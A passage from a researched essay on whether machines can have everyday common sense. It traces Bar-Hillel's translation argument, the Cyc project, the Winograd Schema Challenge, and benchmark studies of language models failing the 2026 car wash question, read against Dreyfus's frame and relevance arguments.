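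Bar-Hillel's colleagues asked why nobody could give the machine the missing facts. He answered that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". In a sense, people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

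He therefore claimed that good translation sometimes depends on knowledge of the world, and that machines cannot have that knowledge. He was less consistent about the strength of the second claim. "Imaginable" suggests an in-principle argument, but elsewhere in the same text he ruled out high-quality automatic translation only for the foreseeable future. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of automatic translation, even for scientific texts, "will never approach that of qualified human translators".

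Bar-Hillel did not think sentences like his were common, and he accepted that a whole article might contain none. But as long as some occurred, a person would have to check the machine's work. He also warned against judging progress by the number of ambiguities a program had removed. Suppose a program settles sixteen words of a twenty-word Russian sentence and leaves three possible English words for each of the other four. The sentence then has 3⁴ = 81 possible translations, down from tens of thousands. He expected the last ambiguities to take many times as much work as the rest, even though the job would look nearly done, and he expected a few percent to remain whatever the effort.

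### Writing the encyclopedia by hand

In 1984 the American AI researcher Douglas Lenat and his colleague Mary Shepherd began to write the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had thought absurd. They called the project Cyc. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) used the box and the pen to explain why it was necessary. He argued that a program could not understand language without everyday knowledge, and could not pick up that knowledge by reading until it understood language. He also thought that statistics about which words occur together would not settle what such sentences mean. The only solution he saw was for people to write roughly a million facts by hand, after which the program would know enough to learn more by reading. By his own account, he and Shepherd started "knowing we had little chance of success".

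Cyc's entries are facts too obvious for an ordinary encyclopedia. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. The staff wrote these facts in an extended form of predicate logic, a formal language for statements about objects and their relations, so that the program could combine them to draw conclusions.

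Lenat partly answered the problem of infinitely many facts with general rules. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, so entering facts such as "surgeons are rarely masons" separately would have taken about a million entries. Its staff instead entered one rule, that two occupations probably have nothing to do with each other unless one is a kind of the other, and about a thousand facts such as "surgeons are doctors", from which the program could work out the rest.

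Exceptions were harder to handle. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except in the dark or during heart surgery. Cyc therefore treats each entry as true by default, and only within certain contexts. A context is a set of assumptions, for example that there is enough light and that everyone is awake and can see. The entry "You cannot see anything" belongs to the context of total darkness, so it does not contradict the entry about noses. When the program carries an entry from one context to another, it must also carry over any assumptions that the two do not share. If entries still conflict, it collects the arguments on each side and compares them. The team at first gave every entry a numerical degree of certainty, but this became unmanageable once dozens of people were making up figures for hundreds of thousands of rules.

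Dreyfus reissued his 1972 book in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*, and he was still arguing against this approach in 1998. The notes *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* describe Cyc as a continuation of Marvin Minsky's "frames", data structures that list the essential and typical features of a thing. The next day, in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, he discussed a children's story in which someone wants to give Jack a present he already has. To follow the story, a program seems to need the rule that people don't want a second one of something they own. But the rule is false for dollar bills, marbles and cookies, and these exceptions have exceptions, since a person can have too many marbles. It is also unclear whether the rule belongs with birthday parties, household objects or gifts.

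Cyc's defaults and contexts were designed to handle rules that are only usually true, so exceptions alone do not refute it. But somebody still has to write down all the exceptions, and the program has to find the context that applies. Finding it is a case of the relevance problem, which is how to tell which of countless unstated facts matter in a situation without checking them all. This problem is closely related to what AI researchers call the frame problem.

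According to Dreyfus, Minsky had once thought that common sense would take about 100,000 facts. By 1995 Cyc had about a million entries, the product of roughly a hundred person-years. In *Cyc*, Liu puts the total after forty years at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Lenat expected Cyc to begin taking over its own education in the mid-1990s, but these figures suggest that it never did. If Cyc had learned to read, the rate of production should have risen many times over, but it averaged about 10,000 entries per person-year up to 1995 and about 15,000 over the whole forty years.

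Cyc did produce some useful software. By 1995 a prototype could find absurdities in databases, such as employees hired before they were born. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, to find patients for clinical studies. Doctors would type a request in English, and the program would explain step by step why it had chosen each patient. The developers first had to add new knowledge to Cyc and build a new interface.

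Liu finds no evidence that Cyc reached general intelligence, and adds that the company's secrecy made matters worse. Others are kinder. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", although he never managed to use it. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, credits Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work.

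That effort makes Cyc the critics' best evidence against the machines they were writing about. It supports one part of their argument, that people cannot in practice write down enough everyday knowledge for a program to understand ordinary language. Bar-Hillel made this claim 24 years before the project began, so it easily passes the timing test. It does less well on the rival test, because Lenat also gave himself little chance. Cyc's failure is not evidence about whether a machine could acquire the same knowledge without anyone writing it down.

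### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of everyday knowledge that needed no expert judge. He described it more fully in 2012 in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, written with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. The three considered the test far beyond the programs of the time. The paper gives this example: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The program has to say whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase.

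They called such a pair a Winograd schema, after an example that the computer scientist Terry Winograd had published in 1972. In it, councillors refused demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence". Most readers take "they" to be the councillors in the first version and the demonstrators in the second. Lenat had cited nearly the same pair, with police in place of councillors, as another reason to build Cyc.

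The challenge gives a program one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, which defeats many simple tricks. For example, a program that always picks the nearer noun gives the same answer to both sentences in a pair, so it is right about exactly one of them and its expected score is 50%.

Levesque and colleagues also tried to make the schemas "Google-proof", so that searching a large body of text would not reveal the answer. They excluded a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since only the women could be pregnant and only the pills could be carcinogenic. In a sentence about a racing car zooming past a school bus, they changed the racing car to a delivery truck because "racing car" and "fast" often appear together. With such clues removed, they thought it "wildly implausible" that statistics about "feared" and "advocated" would show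 which group Winograd's sentence meant, so a program would have to know why councils refuse permits.

They therefore thought explicitly written knowledge, of the kind Lenat was collecting, was the most likely way to succeed. But the challenge did not require it. If statistical methods turned out to work better, they wrote, "so be it".

### From guessing to near-human scores

The only contest took place in 2016. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that six programs attempted the qualifying round, which had 60 pronoun questions taken mostly from published writing. Most entrants had given their programs the specific knowledge needed for the published examples, and these programs did no better than chance on new ones. The best program, a neural network, scored 58%. According to the contest's web page, NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*,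 nobody won a prize and the second round never happened.

A later experiment shows that the hand-written approach got stuck on translating sentences into logic. In 2019 Arpit Sharma built a reasoning program that solved 84.2% of the schemas when people translated the sentences and supplied the background knowledge. When software translated the sentences instead, the same program solved fewer than half. Dreyfus had made a similar complaint about the General Problem Solver.

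Language models need neither step. In one common method, researchers replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and the model calculates which version is more probable. Researchers can also train the model further on thousands of similar questions. The table gives results that Kocijan and colleagues collected.

| Year | System | 273 original schemas | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
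| – | Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| 2018 | Hand-written rules plus web searches | 57.1% | – |
| 2018 | Early language model | 63.7% | – |
| 2019 | GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI | 70.7% | – |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, a language model with further training on WinoGrande | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no further training on pronoun questions | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| 2021 | UNICORN, a language model with further training on WinoGrande and other common-sense questions | – | 91.3% |
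| – | People | 92.1% (on 143 of them) | 94% |

To make the test harder, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande. They paid online workers to write about 44,000 sentences, then removed those with giveaway patterns. They used RoBERTa to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, trained many simple classifiers on random samples of these lists, and discarded sentences that more than three quarters of the classifiers got right. They repeated this until about 12,000 remained. But Kocijan and colleagues found that some of the remaining sentences were poor questions. In one, the solver had to choose whether square tablecloths could not cover round tables because the tablecloths or the tables "were square". For more than half of the remaining sentences, the filter had also removed the twin, which had protected against simple tricks.

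Levesque and colleagues had a much cruder kind of statistics in mind. They checked some of their schemas by counting Google results for short phrases, whereas a language model's prediction depends on the whole passage. Centrone, Perini Brogi and Reifberger (2024), in *Machine Translation*, use the sentence "He saw her duck", followed by one about her fear of a football. "Duck" could be a bird or a movement. In their illustration, a statistical system gives the French verb for ducking a probability of 0.9, because "football" appears nearby, and the French word for the bird only 0.1. The system doesn't need a hand-written rule about how people react to an approaching football. Centrone and colleagues conclude that language models' success at translation calls Dreyfus's criticism into question, at least as far as behaviour is concerned.

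### What the defeat meant

In 2012 the inventors of the challenge believed that a program would need everyday knowledge to pass. Once programs did pass, the inventors had to conclude either that the programs had such knowledge or that the test didn't require it. Davis and Morgenstern, who co-wrote the 2022 review, drew the second conclusion. Kocijan and colleagues wrote that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, but not an adequate test of common sense.

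Others had warned of this from the start. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Davis in an email that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques and no understanding. Two months later the researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably solve it with the right resources. Vid Kocijan, the review's first author, was a graduate student when he built one of the first programs to do much better than chance.

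The review had some evidence for its verdict. Yanai Elazar and colleagues (2021) found that scores fell significantly when they marked answers more strictly and removed leftover clues. Models that chose the right noun often failed to pick the right explanation for their choice. But the clues that people can easily spot do not account for the high scores. Paul Trichelair and colleagues had found that simple word associations give away the answers to 37 of the 273 original schemas. A program that solved those 37 and guessed the other 236 would get about 155 right, or 57%, whereas RoBERTa scored 90%.

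The review also suggested that a model might use its knowledge of sizes to settle pronouns and for nothing else. Results from machine translation offer some support for this. *The Box is in the Pen* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presents a test named after Bar-Hillel's sentence, with 1,200 items that each pair an ambiguous sentence with two translations, only one of which makes sense. Neural translation systems ranked the sensible translation higher 60.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the same year, GPT-3 scored 88.3% on the original schemas. The comparison is imperfect because the translation systems were different models with different training. But the result does show that Bar-Hillel's problem still caused errors in machine translation sixty years after he described it.

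### Simple questions for GPT-2 and GPT-3

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also worked on the 2022 review, tested language models more informally by giving them the beginning of a simple story to continue. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, a 2022 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, reprints many of the results. In January 2020 Marcus published a list of GPT-2's failures. When someone put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When a water bottle broke and all the water came out, GPT-2 wrote that this left "roughly 6-8 drops of beer". Marcus concluded that GPT-2 had been a huge test of the idea that a system can learn everything from experience, and that the idea had so far failed.

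GPT-3 came out later that year, and Marcus and Davis published a new list. In one story, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to cut the door in half with a table saw. A third, the story of Jack's present, comes from Eugene Charniak's 1972 doctoral thesis. One girl says Jack already has a top, and GPT-3's continuation has her add that he "will get a top".

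In 2022 Alexander gave the same openings to a newer version of GPT-3. It corrected five to seven of nine GPT-2 failures, depending on how strict the marking is, and he scored it 4.5 out of 6 on failures of the original GPT-3. He pointed out that a new model tended to fix each list of failures within a year or two, and he cited this record to explain his bet that image generators would improve in the same way.

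Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could detect improvement but not decline. This is a serious flaw because GPT-3's answers vary between runs. If it had a 45% chance of answering any question correctly on each run, retesting six old failures would produce two or three successes even if the model hadn't changed.

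Davis and Marcus repeated their whole set of tests. GPT-3 had succeeded in 71 of 157 (45%) in 2020, and it succeeded in 40 of 80 (50%) in 2022. With only 80 tests in 2022, the difference could easily be chance. Some answers had got worse. Asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, the 2020 version correctly answered seven, but the 2022 version answered five. The newer version also suggested eating soup with a fork. They agreed that its answers were less bizarre and its mistakes subtler, but they marked strictly. For example, they failed it for suggesting folding, rolling or cutting a piece of fabric to fit it into a small box.

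Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a reader of Alexander's blog gave it all fifteen questions from the post, and it answered every one correctly. The questions were again all ones that earlier models had failed, and the reader marked the answers himself. But chance might explain Alexander's score and not this one, because a model with even odds on each question would get all fifteen right only about once in 33,000 attempts.

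### Had the models seen the answers?

All these questions were on the internet, so they might have been in a model's training data. For this reason, Marcus has warned against testing models on well-known examples word for word. Alexander tried a similar question alongside each original to check that OpenAI had not simply added the answers, and found no sign that it had. The person who tested GPT-4 reworded a couple of the questions and got equally good answers. Both checks were informal, and the second covered very few questions. But the articles by Marcus and Davis mostly printed wrong answers, so copying from them would not have helped much.

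Winograd schemas provide a better check, because some of them were kept secret. One version of the test, WNLI, takes its 145 test questions from these unpublished schemas. Kocijan and colleagues report that RoBERTa scored 85.6% on them, compared with 90.1% on the published ones, and another system reached 89%. People score about 96%. Memorised answers may have added a few points to the scores on published schemas, but they cannot explain most of the rise from 50%.

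A model may also fail to give an answer that is already in print. Farrell (2024), in *You, human*, asked for Italian translations of Bar-Hillel's passage, published 64 years earlier. GPT-4 translated "pen" as "penna", the writing instrument. The translation programs Google Translate and DeepL chose "recinto", an enclosure such as one for sheep. Farrell, a professional translator, denies that this shows any awareness of size. He adds that the passage is ambiguous even for people, since John might live on a farm. That is a fair point about the kind of enclosure, but it does not make a writing pen a sensible choice.

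Bar-Hillel's prediction passes the specificity test unusually well, because he named both the sentence and the mistake. He also does well on the reason test, since translation programs kept failing on sentences that depend on knowledge of the world. But Lenat and the inventors of the Winograd challenge made the same diagnosis and expected the task to be very hard without concluding that it was impossible, so decades of failure did not support his view over theirs. The persistence test counts most heavily against him, because statistical learning from very large amounts of text greatly reduced this kind of error. The full report to which he attached his demonstration, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, has a section criticising "the Overestimation of Statistics".

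Farrell still defends the other half of Bar-Hillel's argument, that people work out facts they have never stored. If Bar-Hillel was right, he says, no language model will ever be large enough. But a model doesn't have to store every fact if it can infer some of them, and the mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 are long chains of inference that no one had written before. Farrell's own example is that GPT-4 repeatedly failed to translate the Italian film title *Brian di Nazareth* as *Monty Python's Life of Brian*. This doesn't test inference, because the Italian distributor chose a different name and no amount of reasoning would produce the English one.

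## The car wash question and the problem of relevance

A machine can have a piece of everyday knowledge and still fail to use it when it matters. In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026). But the car has to be at the car wash, so he should drive.

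The post drew 943 comments on the technology forum Hacker News. Some connected it with the frame problem, which researchers in symbolic AI ran into in the 1960s. The name now covers two problems. The narrow one is how to state everything an action leaves unchanged, and logicians have largely solved it. The wide one is the relevance problem, which the Cyc project encountered when its program had to find the right context for a rule.

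### The frame problem

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the narrow problem in 1969. They wanted a program to make plans by logical deduction from statements about the present situation and about what each action changes, but those statements were not enough. In one of their examples, a person looks up a number in the phone book and then calls it. The program could not prove that this plan would work until they added the statement that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

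They noted that with n actions and m changeable facts, a programmer might have to write m × n such statements. The table shows a small case with three actions and five facts.

| Action | Where the person is | Where the car is | Whether the car is clean | The car's colour | Whether the car wash is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the car wash | Changes | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Drive to the car wash | Changes | Changes | Same | Same | Same |
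| Wash the car | Same | Same | Changes | Same | Same |

Only four of the fifteen entries are changes. Each of the other eleven needs its own statement, known as a frame axiom. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts there would be 100,000 entries, nearly all of them "same". One of the eleven frame axioms is that walking somewhere leaves the car where it was, which the chatbots overlooked.

Raymond Reiter published a widely used solution in 1991. The programmer writes one rule for each fact, listing everything that can change it, instead of going through every action. For example, the car is at the car wash after an action if somebody has just driven it there, or it was already there and nobody has just driven it away. Five rules then replace fifteen entries. However, the programmer still has to decide in advance which facts to include.

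Daniel Dennett took up the wide problem in 1984 with a story about three robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so the first robot pulls the wagon out. It knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but has not worked out that the bomb will come along. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this robot has finished proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. They teach a third robot to ignore irrelevant consequences, and it sits outside the room, identifying thousands of them and ignoring each one, until its bomb goes off.

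The chatbots missed that walking would leave the car behind, which is roughly the reverse of the first robot's failure to recognize that the bomb would move with the wagon.

### Dreyfus's horse race

Dreyfus had described the wide problem in 1965 with the example of a bet on a horse race. Bettors usually look at a horse's age, its jockey and its past results. Dreyfus conceded that a machine limited to these facts might estimate a horse's chances better than an average handicapper. But other facts can decide a particular race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a fight the jockey has just had with the owner. A machine could never finish examining every such possibility, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss the decisive fact. Papert replied that people miss things too, but this does not explain how they so often think of the right one.

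Dreyfus also considered a machine that looks at a few of the neglected facts at random, but objected that it would need a list to draw them from. Chess has such a list because its rules fix everything that can happen in a game, but nobody can write one for the real world. He thought people cope there through fringe consciousness, as they do in chess. Their goals determine what is relevant, and those goals depend on needs they often cannot state precisely until they find out what satisfies them.

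This dilemma, at least as Dreyfus put it, does not apply to a language model. Every word of the question affects the calculation, and the trained weights determine how much, so the model does not need to go through a list of facts and select which ones to consider. It therefore always finishes, but the decisive fact may have too little effect on the answer.

### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

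The software company Opper put the question to 53 models (Wunderlich, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). On a single run, 42 of them answered "walk". Opper then ran each model ten times. Five models were right every time, 15 some of the time, and 33 never.

Most of the wrong answers recommended walking because 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car was still at home. The reasoning behind some right answers was no better. On the single run, Perplexity's Sonar recommended driving, on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In all ten later runs, it gave the same argument but recommended walking.

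For comparison, the company Rapidata asked 10,000 people the same question, and 71.5% said drive. They had only two buttons to choose from and no reason to think for long, but the results still suggest that a wrong answer doesn't prove a lack of common sense. Only seven of the 53 models did better than these people over ten runs.

### Distance against the hidden condition

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much the distance counts and how much the unstated condition counts. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so they could read off the exact probability of each answer. For each question they calculated

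s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

which is positive when the model prefers walking. They did this for a car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and for a coffee shop at the same distances. Walking makes sense if the coffee shop is near, but it never makes sense for the car wash. If the hidden condition governed the decision, the car wash score would stay below zero at every distance.

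It did not in six of the seven models. Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is typical. At 10 metres it scored 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash. The lower score still means walking was about e^4.9 ≈ 134 times as probable as driving. The model switched to driving between 3 and 5 kilometres for coffee, and between 1 and 2 kilometres for the car wash. The hidden condition lowered the curve by 2.9 on average and left its shape much the same. The other models' curves also kept their shape, with average shifts from 2.0 to 10.1.

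GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues argue that it was right for a poor reason. The condition shifted its curve by only 2.5, but that was enough to make it prefer driving because it hardly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, where it scored 0.9. Its car wash score also kept falling as the distance grew.

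That part of their case is weaker than the rest. Someone who knows the car has to come along may still be surer about driving 50 kilometres than 50 metres, so a falling curve is not in itself a mistake. And any two scores that fall steadily with distance will have similar shapes. The stronger evidence is that six models preferred walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving only when it was far away. The method also made the models answer without reasoning first, and some results were absurd, such as GPT-OSS-20B's preference for walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away.

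### Which conditions the models miss

To find out how far the problem extends beyond car washes, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark, a set of 500 everyday questions. In most of them, an obvious cue such as a short distance or a low price favours one action, but an unstated condition rules it out. They ran 14 models ten times on each question. The table gives the average accuracy on the 142 basic questions in which the condition applies.

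| Hidden condition | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| An object must be present | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| The means must be able to do the job | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| The action must be possible to begin with | A car with a flat tyre cannot be driven to the garage | 93.3% |
| The place must offer the service | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
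| A step or a time limit must be met | The shop has already closed | 81.7% |

Accuracy also depended on the strength of the cue, rising from 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a weak one in 19 scenarios that the researchers wrote in three versions. So models did not simply lack the relevant fact, since a car must be at the car wash to be washed, whether the car wash is 50 metres or two miles away.

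*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) found a similar weakness using a different set of 100 questions in 20 categories. One question asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore to get a boat repaired. Eight models averaged only 40% on questions of this type, and GPT-4o got none right. Claude Opus 4.6 with extra time to reason had the highest overall score, 80.3%. Each category had only five questions, and Tang did not formally test people. Tang argues that models fail because walking to a nearby place is the right advice in most of the situations they have learned from, so they have to override a pattern that usually works.

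### Taking the condition away

A model that always recommends driving would answer the car wash question correctly without taking the car into account. Li and colleagues therefore built a second test, CORE-100, from 100 pairs of scenarios. The hidden condition applies in one version of each pair, and changing a word or two removes it in the other, so the opposite action becomes sensible. They started with 141 candidates and kept pairs for which at least four out of five people agreed on the right action in each version.

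They scored each model by its selectivity,

S = p(active) − p(removed),

where p(active) is how often the model chooses the action that the condition requires when the condition applies, and p(removed) is how often it chooses the same action when the condition is gone. In one pair, the only difference is that a couch becomes a lamp. A couch is too heavy to carry and a lamp is not. Suppose a model answers each version seven times. It chooses the action that suits the couch in all seven runs about the couch, but also in two of the seven about the lamp. Its selectivity on this pair is 7/7 − 2/7 ≈ 0.71. A model that always chose that action would score 1 − 1 = 0, and one that never chose it would score 0 − 0 = 0.

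The people who rated the scenarios had a selectivity of 0.867. Of the ten models, only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher, at 0.876. The others ranged from 0.843 for the older DeepSeek R1 to 0.410 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The human score is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose the pairs, which excluded pairs that divided people. The uncertainty ranges of the top four models also all include the human score, so the ranking doesn't clearly separate those models from people.

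All ten models erred more often by applying a condition that was absent than by missing one that was present. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that was present, but it applied absent ones 18% of the time, compared with about 10% for people, so it ranked only fourth. GPT-5.4 made the same error when the researchers used it to mark answers. When they told it the hidden condition from the original version, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the altered version as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes.

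Models again tended to miss conditions that required an object to be present. Across the ten models, they chose the right action 73% of the time for these conditions and at least 92% of the time for every other kind. GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. One scenario asks whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, and the models said to drive only 46% of the time on average.

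### Knowledge that models have and do not apply

Several experiments count against the simplest explanation for the car wash answers, which is that models do not know that washing a car requires the car.

Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question, with the distance changed to 100 metres, 20 times under each of several conditions. With no further instructions, the model never said to drive. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 cases. The follow-up was a leading question, but a model could hardly use the hint without knowing that the car has to be at the car wash.

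Giving the model a relevant fact in advance helped less than having it describe the problem first. When Jo told the model that the user's Honda Civic was parked in the driveway at home, it answered "drive" in 6 of 20 runs. When Jo instead told it to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, it answered "drive" in 17 of 20. The task it wrote was about getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of those runs, and about the person in the three failures. The instructions added no facts about cars, so the improvement came from making the model state the goal before it answered.

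The effect depended on the model reasoning before it answered. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 runs with the same short instructions. When Jo put those instructions inside a longer prompt from a commercial interview coach, which also told the model to lead with specifics, accuracy fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another. In one run the model first recommended walking, then correctly explained why the car had to be at the car wash.

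Jo's studies test a single question, and only in the version where driving is right, so a prompt that made a model say "drive" to everything would have looked just as good. When Li and colleagues tried three similar prompts on four models with their paired scenarios, only one of the twelve combinations brought a reliable improvement, of 0.04. With another prompt, which told the models to imagine that the main object or place was unavailable, DeepSeek R1 applied absent conditions 31 percentage points more often. These models already missed few conditions, so the result does not contradict Jo's, but it suggests that such prompts do not fix the problem in general.

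The largest study of unused knowledge is *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the SaliTrap benchmark. Its 1,145 items are requests for help with plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. Each item includes numbers that could prompt the model to start calculating. To pass, a model has to point out the problem and refuse to produce the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of 12 models and passed 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5% of the time and MiniMax-M2.7 passed 8.8%.

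Wu and colleagues tested each draft question on a strong model and selected drafts that it failed. If the model passed a naturally worded draft, they rewrote the draft to hide the problem better. Low scores are expected from questions chosen this way, so they don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Comparing the questions with each other is more informative, because models did worse as the number of irrelevant figures in the question grew.

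Wu and colleagues then retested four of the models on cases in which a model had noticed the problem but produced the plan anyway. They gave the models a mild hint to check whether the plan was feasible, pointed out the problem, or asked about the underlying fact without asking for a plan. Every model answered correctly in more than 90% of the cases when told about the problem, and also when asked only about the fact. Wu and colleagues conclude that the wording of the task suppresses knowledge that the models have.

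For the cases they tested, that is convincing, if not very surprising, since the models had already mentioned the problem once. It is weaker evidence about answers in which a model never noticed anything wrong. The retested cases made up about 60% of the items that GLM-5.1 did not pass, but only about a fifth of those DeepSeek R1 did not pass and a quarter for Claude Opus 4.6. Li and colleagues provide some evidence on the rest. Adding a clause that stated the hidden condition raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97%, whereas an irrelevant clause of the same length made no difference, so the model could use the condition once it was mentioned.

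### How well Dreyfus's argument fits

Dreyfus made two claims that are easily confused. The first, his argument from tacit know-how, was that nobody can put everyday background knowledge into a computer. The car wash results give this claim little support, because the models had learned from text that a car must be present to be washed, and they usually stated this fact when asked for it. The second claim was that a computer with plenty of facts would still have trouble telling which of them matter. The results fit this claim much better, since the models had the decisive fact but gave more weight to the short distance.

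The relevance argument passes the timing test, since it came sixty years before the failure, but it does only moderately well on specificity. Dreyfus correctly predicted that machines would overlook decisive facts in everyday situations, but his examples were remote possibilities, such as an allergy to goldenrod, whereas getting the car to the car wash is the purpose of the trip. His argument also gave no reason to expect the most common error on CORE-100, in which models apply a condition that is not there.

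The argument does worse on the reason test. Dreyfus thought that machines would fail because they had to examine facts one at a time or leave them out, and language models do neither. They more likely fail because they have learned from many examples that short distances go with walking. The view that language models learn patterns that usually work, which has its own history in research on shortcut learning, would have predicted the same mistake without Dreyfus's argument. The failure is therefore only weak evidence for his argument over this view. Jo's experiment partly supports his claim that relevance depends on goals, because stating the goal led the model to use the right fact. But a written goal was enough, without the body or felt needs that Dreyfus had thought essential.

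The failure appears to be getting rarer in models of the same general kind, although not with every release. In Opper's test in February, GPT-5 was right in seven of ten runs, but the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. Every older Claude model also scored zero, while Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time. In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, a later comparison, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Grok 4.5 all gave the answer to drive. Each answered only once, and Claude Fable 5's answer included the phrase "a classic trick question", so the models may have done better because the question was already well known.

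No one seems to have published car wash tests of the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The closest evidence on recent models comes from SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning about space, time and social situations that includes trick questions. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* notes that the test's prompt is meant to bring out a model's best performance, so the scores may overstate how well models do when a user asks a question without such a prompt. Nine people who took the test averaged 83.7%. The benchmark's own page lists 41.7% for OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, and 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025. In June 2026 Doroshenko, who tracks AI benchmarks in a newsletter, recorded 81.9% for Claude Fable. The website Tabbit has more recent scores of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro, both slightly above the human average.

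## Networks that learn the wrong feature

The chatbots that recommended walking to the car wash had probably learned to associate short distances with walking, which is usually right. Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a network learns a feature that happens to go with the right answer in training but not elsewhere. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart warned of such errors in neural networks around 1990. They thought that a network does not share people's sense of which things are alike, and that this sense comes from having a human body, needs and culture.

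### What counts as the same type

By then Dreyfus considered symbolic AI finished. He preferred neural networks, but he did not expect them to succeed either. Dreyfus (1992) wrote that the approach was probably just "getting its deserved chance to fail". He gave his reasons in the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do*, and the brothers gave much the same ones in an article, *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992). The argument has six steps:

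1. An intelligent network must generalise. After enough examples of inputs that go with a certain output, it should give the same output for new inputs of the same type.
2. The examples do not settle what "the same type" means. After 2, 4 and 6 most people expect 8, but 10 also fits, because 2, 4, 6 and 10 are each one less than a prime number. People share a sense of which answer is reasonable.
3. A network that gives an unexpected answer may therefore have generalised perfectly well, using a different definition of the type.
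4. Designers can restrict in advance what the network is able to learn. But then the common sense is the designer's, and the network cannot adapt when a new situation calls for something the designer ruled out.
5. People agree with each other because they have similar brains, bodies and upbringings. Dreyfus thought, for example, that our bodies make us see symmetric objects as similar. We would call a system stupid if it treated mirror images as different but grouped together everything with red on it.
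6. So a network must share these things with people if it is to generalise as they do.

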